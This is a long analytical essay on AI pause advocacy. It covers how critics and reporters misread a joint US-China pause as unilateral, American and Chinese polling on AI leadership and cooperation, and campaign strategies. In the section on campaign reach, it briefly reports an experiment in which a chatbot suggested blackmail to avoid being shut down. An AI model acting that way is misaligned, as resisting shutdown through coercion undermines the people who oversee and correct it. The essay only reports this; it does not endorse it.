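There are reasons to think the United States would not agree to pause even if China did. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk to America (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone with these views might prefer to keep racing even if China offered to stop, because a joint pause would also stop America from extending its lead. By November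 he was describing a dialogue with China on superintelligence that covered testing and serious incidents but involved no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

A journalist could find out which objection matters more to him by asking whether America would stop if inspectors confirmed that China had. His claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is also an untested prediction. The Center for American Progress quotes Xi Jinping as saying that people must make sure AI is "always under human control". That is far from an offer to pause, but it suggests that the subject is open to discussion.

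Even if Bessent understood the proposal, his wording could mislead others. Someone who first learns of the idea from him will hear that "we" would pause and the Chinese would not, and may never find out that anyone has proposed an international pause.

### Protesters, reporters and commenters

Some news coverage of the San Francisco march in March 2026 misread the marchers' demand. The nearly 200 marchers asked each AI company to promise to stop if all the others did. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reported this correctly, under a heading that contrasted a conditional pause with a complete halt. Futurism left out the condition, writing that the marchers demanded that Anthropic's chief executive "publicly commit to pausing their development of AI". Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reversed the condition, reporting that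 companies should halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". Under that rule, a company would have to stop if its rivals kept going and could carry on if they all agreed to stop.

These mistakes are of the same kind, though they concern companies rather than countries, and neither reporter had an obvious reason to distort the demand. Careful readers could understand it correctly. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because he admired the demand that each company stop "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

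Many commenters on Alexander's dialogue understood that the pause would be joint and still opposed it. One argued that China might agree because it is behind, but would use the time to catch up in making chips unless the agreement covered chip factories too. Another suggested that China could train AI in secret by using 2% of the battery of every phone that runs WeChat, and others replied that phones are too slow and too hard to coordinate. Several didn't trust the American government either, and one of them expected both governments to negotiate weak inspections on purpose so that each could cheat.

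### Who stops, when and on what condition

One commenter defended the critics by pointing out that the best-known appeals do not explicitly ask for an international agreement. The commenter meant the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), and the superintelligence statement it organised in 2025. The table compares them with PauseAI's proposal of October 2024.

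| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should stop? | "All AI labs" | Not stated | Individual countries, "especially the US", then all members of the United Nations |
| When? | Immediately, for at least six months | Not stated | "Right now" for individual countries, later for the rest |
| Does anyone wait for others to stop? | The pause should "include all key actors", but the letter does not tell a laboratory what to do if others refuse | Not stated | No, though a long pause has to be global |
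| Who enforces it? | The laboratories, or "governments" if they don't act quickly | Not stated | National governments, then an international agency |
| When does it end? | After six months or more, which laboratories should use to agree on safety rules | When scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it | When people know how to build such AI safely and keep it under democratic control |

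All three texts describe how a pause would end. None of them tells a country or company to carry on if its rivals refuse to stop, which is what an American worried about China most wants to know. The word "conditional" can hide this difference, because it fits both the 2025 statement, whose ban would end once certain conditions were met, and the marchers' demand, under which nobody would stop until everyone did. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) fairly described the statement as a call for a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely". A reader of that report still wouldn't know which countries were supposed to impose the ban, because the statement doesn't name any.

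The 2023 letter does not mention China. On whether a pause would let other countries catch up, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that six months is too short for that, and that nobody wins by building AI they can't control. It does not say that other countries would have to stop too. This may have been a reasonable defence of a six-month pause, but it could also be used to defend a unilateral one. Critics who objected that China would not stop had a fair point about the letter, even if the same objection does not apply to the proposals of 2026.

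PauseAI's recent wording is still ambiguous. In March 2026, PauseAI (2026) said it wanted a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". Read literally, the pause comes before the international agreement that ends it, so somebody has to stop without one. A month earlier, in a press release about a march in London, PauseAI (2026) asked chief executives to publicly support a pause as the first step towards international regulation. The group presumably means that the agreement and the pause would begin together, but leaves readers to work this out.

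### Slogans and afterthoughts

The most obvious explanation is that slogans leave out the condition that other countries pause too. "Pause AI" does not specify who should pause, and Americans who hear it from an American campaigner will naturally think of their own country. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has defended "PauseAI NOW" as the simplest message for people to unite around. In her view, it also conveys that people are already in too much danger, and that the technical details can wait until after the pause.

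However, a better slogan would not be enough. "Stop the AI Race" implies more than one competitor, and some reporters still got the demand wrong. A slogan probably misleads people mostly when they hear nothing else. The nuclear freeze campaign's name was just as short, but Fiske found that when pollsters explained the difference, Americans supported a mutual freeze and did not support a unilateral one.

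Campaigners also tend to mention the condition late, even in longer texts. In PauseAI's FAQ, China comes up in the fourteenth of 17 questions, and the sentence about an international pause begins with "Also note". In Trazzi's invitation to the July march, China appears in brackets. The condition about other countries therefore looks like an afterthought, and readers could easily take it for a detail or an excuse, though most Americans would consider it essential.

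Alexander's Supporter mentions China and a bilateral agreement in the first sentence, so presenting the international part as an afterthought can't explain the Opponent's response. If real opponents respond the same way to a proposal that begins like that, they must have some other reason.

### Doubts about China

Some people talk about a unilateral pause because that is what they expect an international pause to become. They think America would keep its promise, China would not, and the treaty would only hide the fact that one country had stopped. The short version, "We can't pause, because China won't," is an argument about the proposal's consequences, but it sounds like a description of the proposal.

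Inspections are supposed to make an international pause safer than stopping alone. Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and lose a month of that lead for every month they stop while China keeps working. If America stops alone for a year, it loses its whole lead. If both countries agree to stop, but China cheats and inspectors find out after three months, America can start again with nine months of its lead left. But someone who thinks inspectors would never catch the cheating will expect America to lose its whole lead in both cases, however often they are told that the pause is bilateral.

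This explanation fits Bessent and many of the commenters better than the others. It also suggests that campaigners may be giving the wrong reply when they complain that nobody wants a unilateral pause, because the sceptic is worried about China's intentions, not theirs. Campaigners would do better to explain how long cheating could go unnoticed and what America would do when it found out.

### Opponents with something to gain

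A unilateral pause is much easier to attack than an international one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about inspections and can accuse campaigners of weakening their own country, as the Opponent in Alexander's dialogue does by calling the idea "dangerously close to treason". One commenter on the dialogue suggested assuming that many supporters of a pause work for China. People who invest in AI or run AI companies have an additional reason to prefer arguing against a unilateral pause.

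There is little evidence that anyone misrepresents the proposal on purpose. Another commenter wrote that discussions with the investor Marc Andreessen and with David Sacks go almost exactly like the dialogue, but did not quote any. Motives are also hard to judge from a single remark. Better evidence would be a critic who acknowledges that the proposal covers China, then calls it unilateral again in front of a different audience.

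Alexander's dialogue has the same fault to some extent. He gives every good argument against a pause to the Supporter and leaves the Opponent with none, and several readers complained that they couldn't send it to anyone who disagreed without insulting them. Some people took it for an ordinary argument for a pause and replied that nobody can stop AI.

### Advocates of a unilateral pause

Alexander challenges critics to name someone who wants a unilateral pause. Elmore comes close, because she thinks each country has a moral duty to stop regardless of what the others do, though she considers it ideal for everyone to pause. She has also written, as a personal opinion, that "unilateral pauses would make the world safer compared to no pauses". One chapter of an older interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, is titled "China Won’t Be Racing Just Yet So The US Should Pause".

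She argues that other countries copy America's most advanced research, so they would also slow down if America stopped. Another participant in the same online discussion suggested that a rival might feel less need to hurry, or might gain a large enough lead to be careful. Their main opponent there, who supports an international agreement, replied that America would still lose some of its lead. He argued that the race would then be closest just as AI became most dangerous, when a country without a comfortable lead would find it hardest to stop for safety. He compared a unilateral pause to NATO destroying its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

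Few campaigners seem to share Elmore's view, but she leads one of the best-known groups, so critics have a real example to cite. Campaigners can also misread critics. In that discussion, a PauseAI campaigner took criticism of the 2023 letter as an attack on an international pause, and explained that "pause" meant an international pause to her.

Many more campaigners leave open what they would want if China refused. One commenter on the dialogue thought that most supporters of a joint pause would rather pause alone than carry on, and saw their talk of China as a way to silence objections. A campaigner could easily disprove this by saying, "If China refuses, we don't stop," but that is awkward to say for someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it.

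### Does a treaty need exact text first?

Draft treaties already exist, although some critics who accept that a pause would be international object that nobody has worked out what the treaty would say. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that would ban AI development above a certain amount of computing power, and Yudkowsky and Soares's website has an annotated draft.

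The policy researcher David Manheim argues instead that countries can start negotiating without exact rules, as long as they share a clear goal and can check and enforce whatever they agree. The countries that began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021 wanted a binding agreement but had different ideas about what it was for, and he thinks they ended up with hardly any real commitments. By contrast, the nuclear powers agreed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and they dealt with one part of the problem at a time, including treaties on testing in 1963, the spread of weapons in 1968 and the size of arsenals in 1972. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have settled everything at once by putting all nuclear weapons under international control, failed.

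Manheim is right about how treaties begin, and a reader who agreed with him pointed out that trade negotiators don't start with a finished text either. But the nuclear example is not very reassuring for people who think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The test ban came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and both sides built enormous arsenals in the meantime. Manheim himself says the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly.

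A draft treaty can be useful even if no government adopts it, because wording such as "each Party shall prohibit" is very hard to mistake for a call for a unilateral pause. But details also give critics more to attack. One critic objected that the draft linked to the book would restrict groups of as few as 16 of the leading AI chips and still could not catch someone who spread their training over many places. For most audiences, it is probably enough to explain who would stop, who would check, and what would happen if someone refused or cheated, without giving the number of chips.

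### How to measure what people understand by "pause"

Researchers do not seem to have tested what people take the word "pause" to mean. PauseAI's proposal cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause, but the figures do not show whether people imagined America, several countries or a few companies pausing. Proposals also differ in when a pause would start or end. Alexander's earlier article *Pause For Thought* distinguishes a "Simple Pause" from a "Regulatory Pause", which would last until society had prepared for more advanced AI. Other campaigners want a treaty under which countries would stop only once official safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

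A survey experiment could randomly give people one of three texts:

- **Slogan:** "Pause AI now."
- **Condition last:** "Pause AI now. We must stop training more powerful AI until we know it is safe. China would have to stop too."
- **Condition first:** "The United States and China should stop training more powerful AI at the same time, with inspectors in both countries. If either refuses, neither has to stop."

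Participants would first explain in their own words who would stop under the proposal, and people who did not know which text each participant had read would sort the answers. Participants would then say what the United States would do under the proposal if China refused, choosing from "stop anyway", "carry on" and "the text doesn't say". Half of them would also read an opponent's reply calling the plan unilateral, so that the study could measure how much the reply changed their understanding.

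Asking people what a text means can change their opinion of it, so a separate group should read the same texts and give only their opinions. The researchers would ask this group whether they support the proposal, how likely they think China is to comply, and whether they would support a pause if inspectors had already confirmed that China had stopped.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People who read only the slogan often think America would stop alone, and people in the other two groups rarely do | The slogan leaves out the condition |
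| The misreading is also common when the condition comes last | The condition comes too late or is too vague |
| People understand the condition but oppose the plan unless China has already stopped | They doubt that China would comply |
| People oppose a pause even if China has already stopped | They do not want a pause at all |
| The opponent's reply makes the misreading much more common | Opponents can create the confusion themselves |

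Testing what people understand would be fairly cheap. If 40% of one group and 30% of another misread the proposal, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing three texts, each with and without the opponent's reply, would take six groups, or about 2,100 people. Measuring changes in opinion would take a much larger sample, because a text that changes what people understand may move their support by only a percentage point or two.

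## Do people prefer cooperation or competition with China, and can messages change that?

An international pause would require the United States and China to work together, so its supporters need to know what Americans think of that. Many Americans want safety rules and some kind of cooperation, but they also want their country to lead in AI, which seems to conflict with those goals.

### The Zhang and Dafoe experiment

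Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe seem to have been the first researchers to test messages on this subject. They describe their experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (January 2019). All 2,000 participants, a representative sample of Americans, read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting an "AI arms race". About a quarter read nothing more. The others also read one of three short articles:

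- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead. A leaked memo from a national security official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- **Danger of an arms race:** The two countries may rush out military AI that they don't fully understand or can't control, and an accident could quickly escalate. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
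- **Common humanity:** The paragraph about danger is the same, but the article ends with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and adds that researchers can also create AI for the good of the world.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it has to give up some advantages.

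Among people who read no article, just under half favoured military investment and just under half favoured cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, which is close to no relationship. If people thought the country had to choose, the correlation would be strongly negative, because those who favoured military investment would tend to reject cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment. With a correlation so near zero, that share should be about half, so the 29% may be the share of all participants who agreed with both.

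Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people don't see a trade-off between investing in military AI and cooperating with China until someone explains it. A campaigner who warns about an arms race may therefore win support for talks with China without reducing support for military AI. Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing articles or videos explaining that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

That advice is sensible, but the correlation is only weak evidence for it. Both statements already mentioned a downside, and many people agreed with both anyway. Some survey participants also agree with almost any statement, which can hide a conflict between two answers. And a person can want both policies without being confused. During the Cold War, the United States built missiles and negotiated limits on them at the same time, and many people thought the missiles gave it something to bargain with.

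### What the 27% measures

Only the article about the danger of an arms race changed people's preferences. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which sounds as if more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

The figure is a relative fall in an average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and counted "don't know" as the overall average (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). The answers in the Center's *Appendix B* give an average score of about 0.61 among people who read no article and 0.45 among those who read about the arms race. That is a 27% fall before rounding, but only about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The share of people who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The Center's *Executive summary* describes the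 effect better, saying that the information "slightly decreases" support.

Even this small effect is uncertain. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 points, nearly as large as the fall. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three articles against the control group on two statements. If none of the articles had any effect, chance alone would still produce at least one difference this large roughly one time in ten.

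The common humanity article gives another reason for doubt, because it contained the same paragraph about danger but left support for military investment almost unchanged. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending reassured people, but the difference could also be due to chance. Averaged across the two articles, support fell by about 0.09 points, which is within the margin of error.

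Support for cooperation rose by about two points among people who read about the arms race, too little to distinguish from chance. The article also didn't clearly make people more likely to see a trade-off between cooperation and competition. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

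### How many Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a competition that America must win. In its survey of 2,000 people that spring, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. But only 37% chose 10, and someone who chose 6, one step above the middle of the scale, may not care very much.

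In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, with answer options in words rather than numbers. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called this extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to choose one of the two strongest answers (54%, compared with 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30.

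Many respondents don't think America is ahead in AI. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was. Zhang and Dafoe's participants had also rated China's AI research slightly higher than America's. Campaigners for a joint pause might expect this belief to help them, since a pause would stop China from getting further ahead. But people could also see a pause as agreeing to stay in second place, and nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

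### Majorities for leading and for safety rules

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 79% of Americans said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. The two figures add up to 159%, so at least 59% of respondents gave both answers.

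These people's views may be consistent, because a person could believe that safety rules would slow American companies a little and still leave them in front. They were also asked about leading without any mention of a downside, and about rules without any mention of China.

Other pollsters have made the trade-off more explicit. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might let China take the lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority still chose the rules, though in an earlier survey by the firm most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. A Politico poll in September 2026 was less encouraging for campaigners. According to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy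 humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

| Poll | What the safer choice might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% choose safety rules, 9% choose speed |
| Swartz | America's lead over China | A majority choose stricter rules |
| Goddard | Slowing down and falling behind | People are split |

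Support appears to shrink as the drawbacks become more concrete. The comparison is rough, because the polls used different samples and "stricter rules" probably sounds milder than "slow down". That difference in wording matters for a pause, which is closer to slowing down, and it helps explain why a campaigner and an official can each cite a poll that seems to settle the matter. Most adults think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026), but that question doesn't tell them what they would give up if development slowed.

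The safer choice in a poll can also appeal to people who want to compete. In a June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who wants to beat China could easily choose it. In the same poll, 50% wanted America to use its advantage, through safety restrictions and testing, to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to outpace China. Neither choice involved an agreement with China.

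*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Respondents preferred compulsory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, however, 63% chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each claim public support by quoting the same survey.

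*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which more people supported rules for AI and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. A coalition of creative organisations that wants such protection commissioned the poll. The ranking is also weaker than the headline suggests, because people who support these rules and protections may not be willing to give up the goal of leading China.

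America's New Majority Project tried to measure whether thinking about China changes people's answers. The pollster asked people about the speed of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, still a minority. The pollster calls the rise "a 14% increase", presumably meaning 14 percentage points, from 19%. That is a large change for a message about policy, but people may have guessed what the pollster was looking for, and no comparison group answered twice without the reminder about China.

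### Cooperation with whom?

When Americans say they favour international cooperation on AI, they may be thinking of allies such as Britain or Japan rather than China. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of its closest allies and 14% alone. Vigers and Lall call this a preference for multilateral work, but people who prefer a coalition could also want it to defeat China.

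When a poll question names China, people's answers depend on what the two countries would do together. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024) cites two American polls from autumn 2023, both by the AI Policy Institute. In one, 59% supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% did not. In the other, 71% disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. People can consistently hold both views, since a ban and withholding chips would both limit what China's armed forces can do.

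But America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI development. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. This distrust is probably one reason why people hear a call for an international pause as a call for America to stop alone. Still, distrust need not make an agreement impossible. Conservative men in the Engagious dial tests backed a binding agreement, and many Americans supported the nuclear freeze even though they expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

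The best recent evidence on international rules comes from an experiment in seven countries in December 2025. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people to compare pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and set rules nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

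People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as strong, and it came from participants in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. An international pause most needs the United States and China, but Americans showed no clear preference between the two kinds of rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones.

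Americans could still support a treaty. They were about evenly divided between two kinds of regulation, and the proposals did not say whether China would obey the same rules. An American who is indifferent to "international collaboration" in general might care a lot about whether Chinese laboratories would stop too. Across all seven countries, people preferred international rules more strongly for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, so campaigners may find it easier to argue for cooperation if they start with weapons.

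### Three very small experiments

Three experiments shared on online forums were designed to make participants more favourable to cooperation on superintelligence. One, with 39 Americans, used a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. Most of those who went through the questions concluded that they would trust nobody. Another, with 40 Americans, used a crisis scenario as its test. The participant is President of the United States and must decide whether to order a pre-emptive strike after China makes a breakthrough in AI.

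Neither exercise noticeably changed people's views on cooperation, which were already very favourable. Agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligence averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale. As one reader objected, people would probably say the same about sole control of almost anything. Agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1, but the question included no mention of any cost or of China taking part.

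In the crisis, 90% of conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, yet the two groups' views on cooperation were indistinguishable. If half the participants faced the crisis, those percentages represent only about ten people in each group, but the difference is so large that it is probably real. As in Zhang and Dafoe's result, people who would attack China in an emergency still said they preferred to work with it.

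The third experiment used a similar crisis with 42 members of an online community that follows AI closely. It measured what they expected to happen in the next 100 years rather than what they wanted to happen.

| Event | Estimate without the crisis | Estimate after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI for new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
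| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that had imagined the crisis, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04. But people who are optimistic about one kind of cooperation tend to be optimistic about the others, so a few optimists in one group of about 21 could raise all four estimates. If the effect is real, a frightening scenario may make agreements seem more likely because people expect governments to be frightened too.

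Samples of this size can reliably detect only very large effects. With 20 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is nine times the average effect of the vaccine messages that Tappin and Hewitt studied. To have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as that average, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. The two experiments that found no change therefore give no reason to think that such messages don't work, and the third justifies a larger study.

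### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

Many scholars think that describing AI as a race is itself dangerous. In the best-known version of this argument, published by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018, a government that believes it is in a race sees every delay as help for its rival. Safety checks cause delays, so it drops or weakens them. The rival sees this, decides it must hurry too, and becomes less willing to share information or negotiate. The two countries can end up in a more dangerous race than the one they imagined, with a greater risk of conflict.

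In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) focuses on the idea that a country racing to lead in AI should drop its rules, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. For example, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might permanently give up protections for an advantage that lasts less than a year.

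Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races to superintelligence could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They think people who compare AI to earlier arms races overlook the last danger. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race, so American talk of a race might provoke one.

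The usual reply to critics of race framing is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the argument that early regulation would sacrifice AI's benefits and give up strategic ground to China. The critics accept part of this. Abiri agrees that AI raises real national security problems, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* grants that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns, though it says others want government contracts or looser rules.

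Both sides could be partly right, since countries that really are competing can still make the competition more dangerous by exaggerating it. They mainly disagree about what China would do if America slowed down. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American restraint might keep it from starting. If they are wrong, China could use the time to get ahead, and a warning against talk of a race would have made America less prepared.

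None of these works tests how listeners respond to talk of a race with China. They analyse strategy, law and the statements of officials and companies. Some provide good evidence that lobbyists use the race argument. The AI Now Institute describes its use against competition and privacy rules, and the China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But legislators may mention China to justify a policy they already wanted, so the argument's popularity doesn't show that it changes anyone's mind.

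Zhang and Dafoe's experiment can't fill this gap, because everyone in it, including the control group, had read an introduction saying that an arms race was beginning. Their nationalist article may have failed to change opinions because that introduction had already produced any effect race framing has. America's New Majority Project found a rise in support for fast development, which is some evidence that thinking about China matters, but the project had no control group. To test the scholars' claim, researchers could describe the same AI law to everyone, tell a random half that America is in a race with China, and measure both support for the law and trust that China would keep an agreement.

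### The Chinese public

American arguments about an international pause often rely on guesses about what "the Chinese" want. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. The Jamestown Foundation's account gives these results:

| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
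| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| All countries should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

The students were optimistic about AI but still wanted the government to regulate it. Most of them also doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States. A student could believe this and still not want to cooperate, for example if they thought the United States would never offer fair terms.

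More of the students opposed a worldwide pause than supported it, whereas 58% to 61% of Americans supported one in a 2023 YouGov poll. The researchers also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, that shows how much the wording matters in China too. In it, 27% supported a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, and only 6% supported one in all research on large models. But 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

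Students at two elite universities don't represent the Chinese public, though many of them will have influential careers. They also had reason to be careful about what they said. The survey was anonymous, but participants gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and the answers in favour of regulation and cooperation match the government's position. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed a broader sample of 2,036 Chinese adults, who preferred national rules to international ones. They also preferred safety to innovation, but so slightly that the difference could be due to chance. These participants may have found it somewhat easier to be honest, because they chose between proposals with several features and did not have to criticise a policy directly.

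Older surveys of Chinese attitudes toward the United States, which did not cover AI, suggest that Chinese opinion may be calmer than it looks online. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation and finds that it is related to dislike of the United States but distinct from it. That distinction would be useful in any new survey about AI. Chinese citizens might support an AI pause that inspectors could check even if they dislike America, or oppose it despite liking America because they expect Washington to cheat.

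## Does campaigning on a single demand help or backfire?

Campaigners who want a pause, a ban or compulsory safety tests have to decide whether to campaign on other issues too. In focused advocacy, a group campaigns on one risk or one demand and leaves related grievances aside. The alternative is a broad alliance of people who object to AI for different reasons, such as its effect on jobs, children or electricity bills.

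A group can have a single demand and still welcome many reasons for it. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US describes the group as open to anyone worried about AI who agrees with its proposed solutions. ControlAI makes a narrower case for its proposed ban on superintelligence, based mainly on the risk of extinction.

### Four campaigns compared

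A campaign's reach is the number of people who see or hear its message. Many of them may not support the demand, and even a popular demand may not lead to any change in the rules.

| Campaign | Demand | Reach | Stated support | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | International ban on superintelligence | Millions of video views, private meetings with lawmakers | 58% of US voters oppose companies building superintelligence | Lawmakers' signatures, but no ban |
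| PauseAI | International pause | Protests of up to about 300 people | From 30% to nearly two-thirds of Americans, depending on the question | No pause |
| Local groups against data centres | Refusal of a particular building, or local limits | Residents and local voters | Majorities in nearly every local vote in November 2026 | Local restrictions, some cancelled projects |
| Midterm campaign groups | Election of friendly candidates | Advertising worth many millions of dollars | No direct measure | A new Congress, but no law yet |

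ControlAI does much of its work in private. Its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, according to the group's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In December 2025, The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The briefings probably account for much of this support, since few politicians would have thought to sign such a call on their own. But binding rules are milder than a ban, and signing doesn't commit anyone to vote for a particular bill.

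ControlAI reaches the public by paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, says he takes all the points of view seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The message can evidently draw nearly two million views through someone who doubts it, and some of the viewers may doubt it too.

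The methods that increase reach can also make a message cruder. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then drew 10 million views.

In a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). These results are encouraging for ControlAI, but no evidence links them to its videos.

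PauseAI relies more on protests, which are small. Elmore has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Trazzi found a one-day PauseAI protest so easy to ignore that he later went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

The group's demand has far more support in polls than at protests, but the level of support depends on the answers a poll offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four answers. Only 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing down over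 stopping. Many people who support a pause in one poll would probably choose a milder option if the poll offered one.

Opponents of data centres, who ask for much less, have won far more. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that they sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results don't represent national opinion, because campaigners presumably sought these votes mostly where they expected to win.

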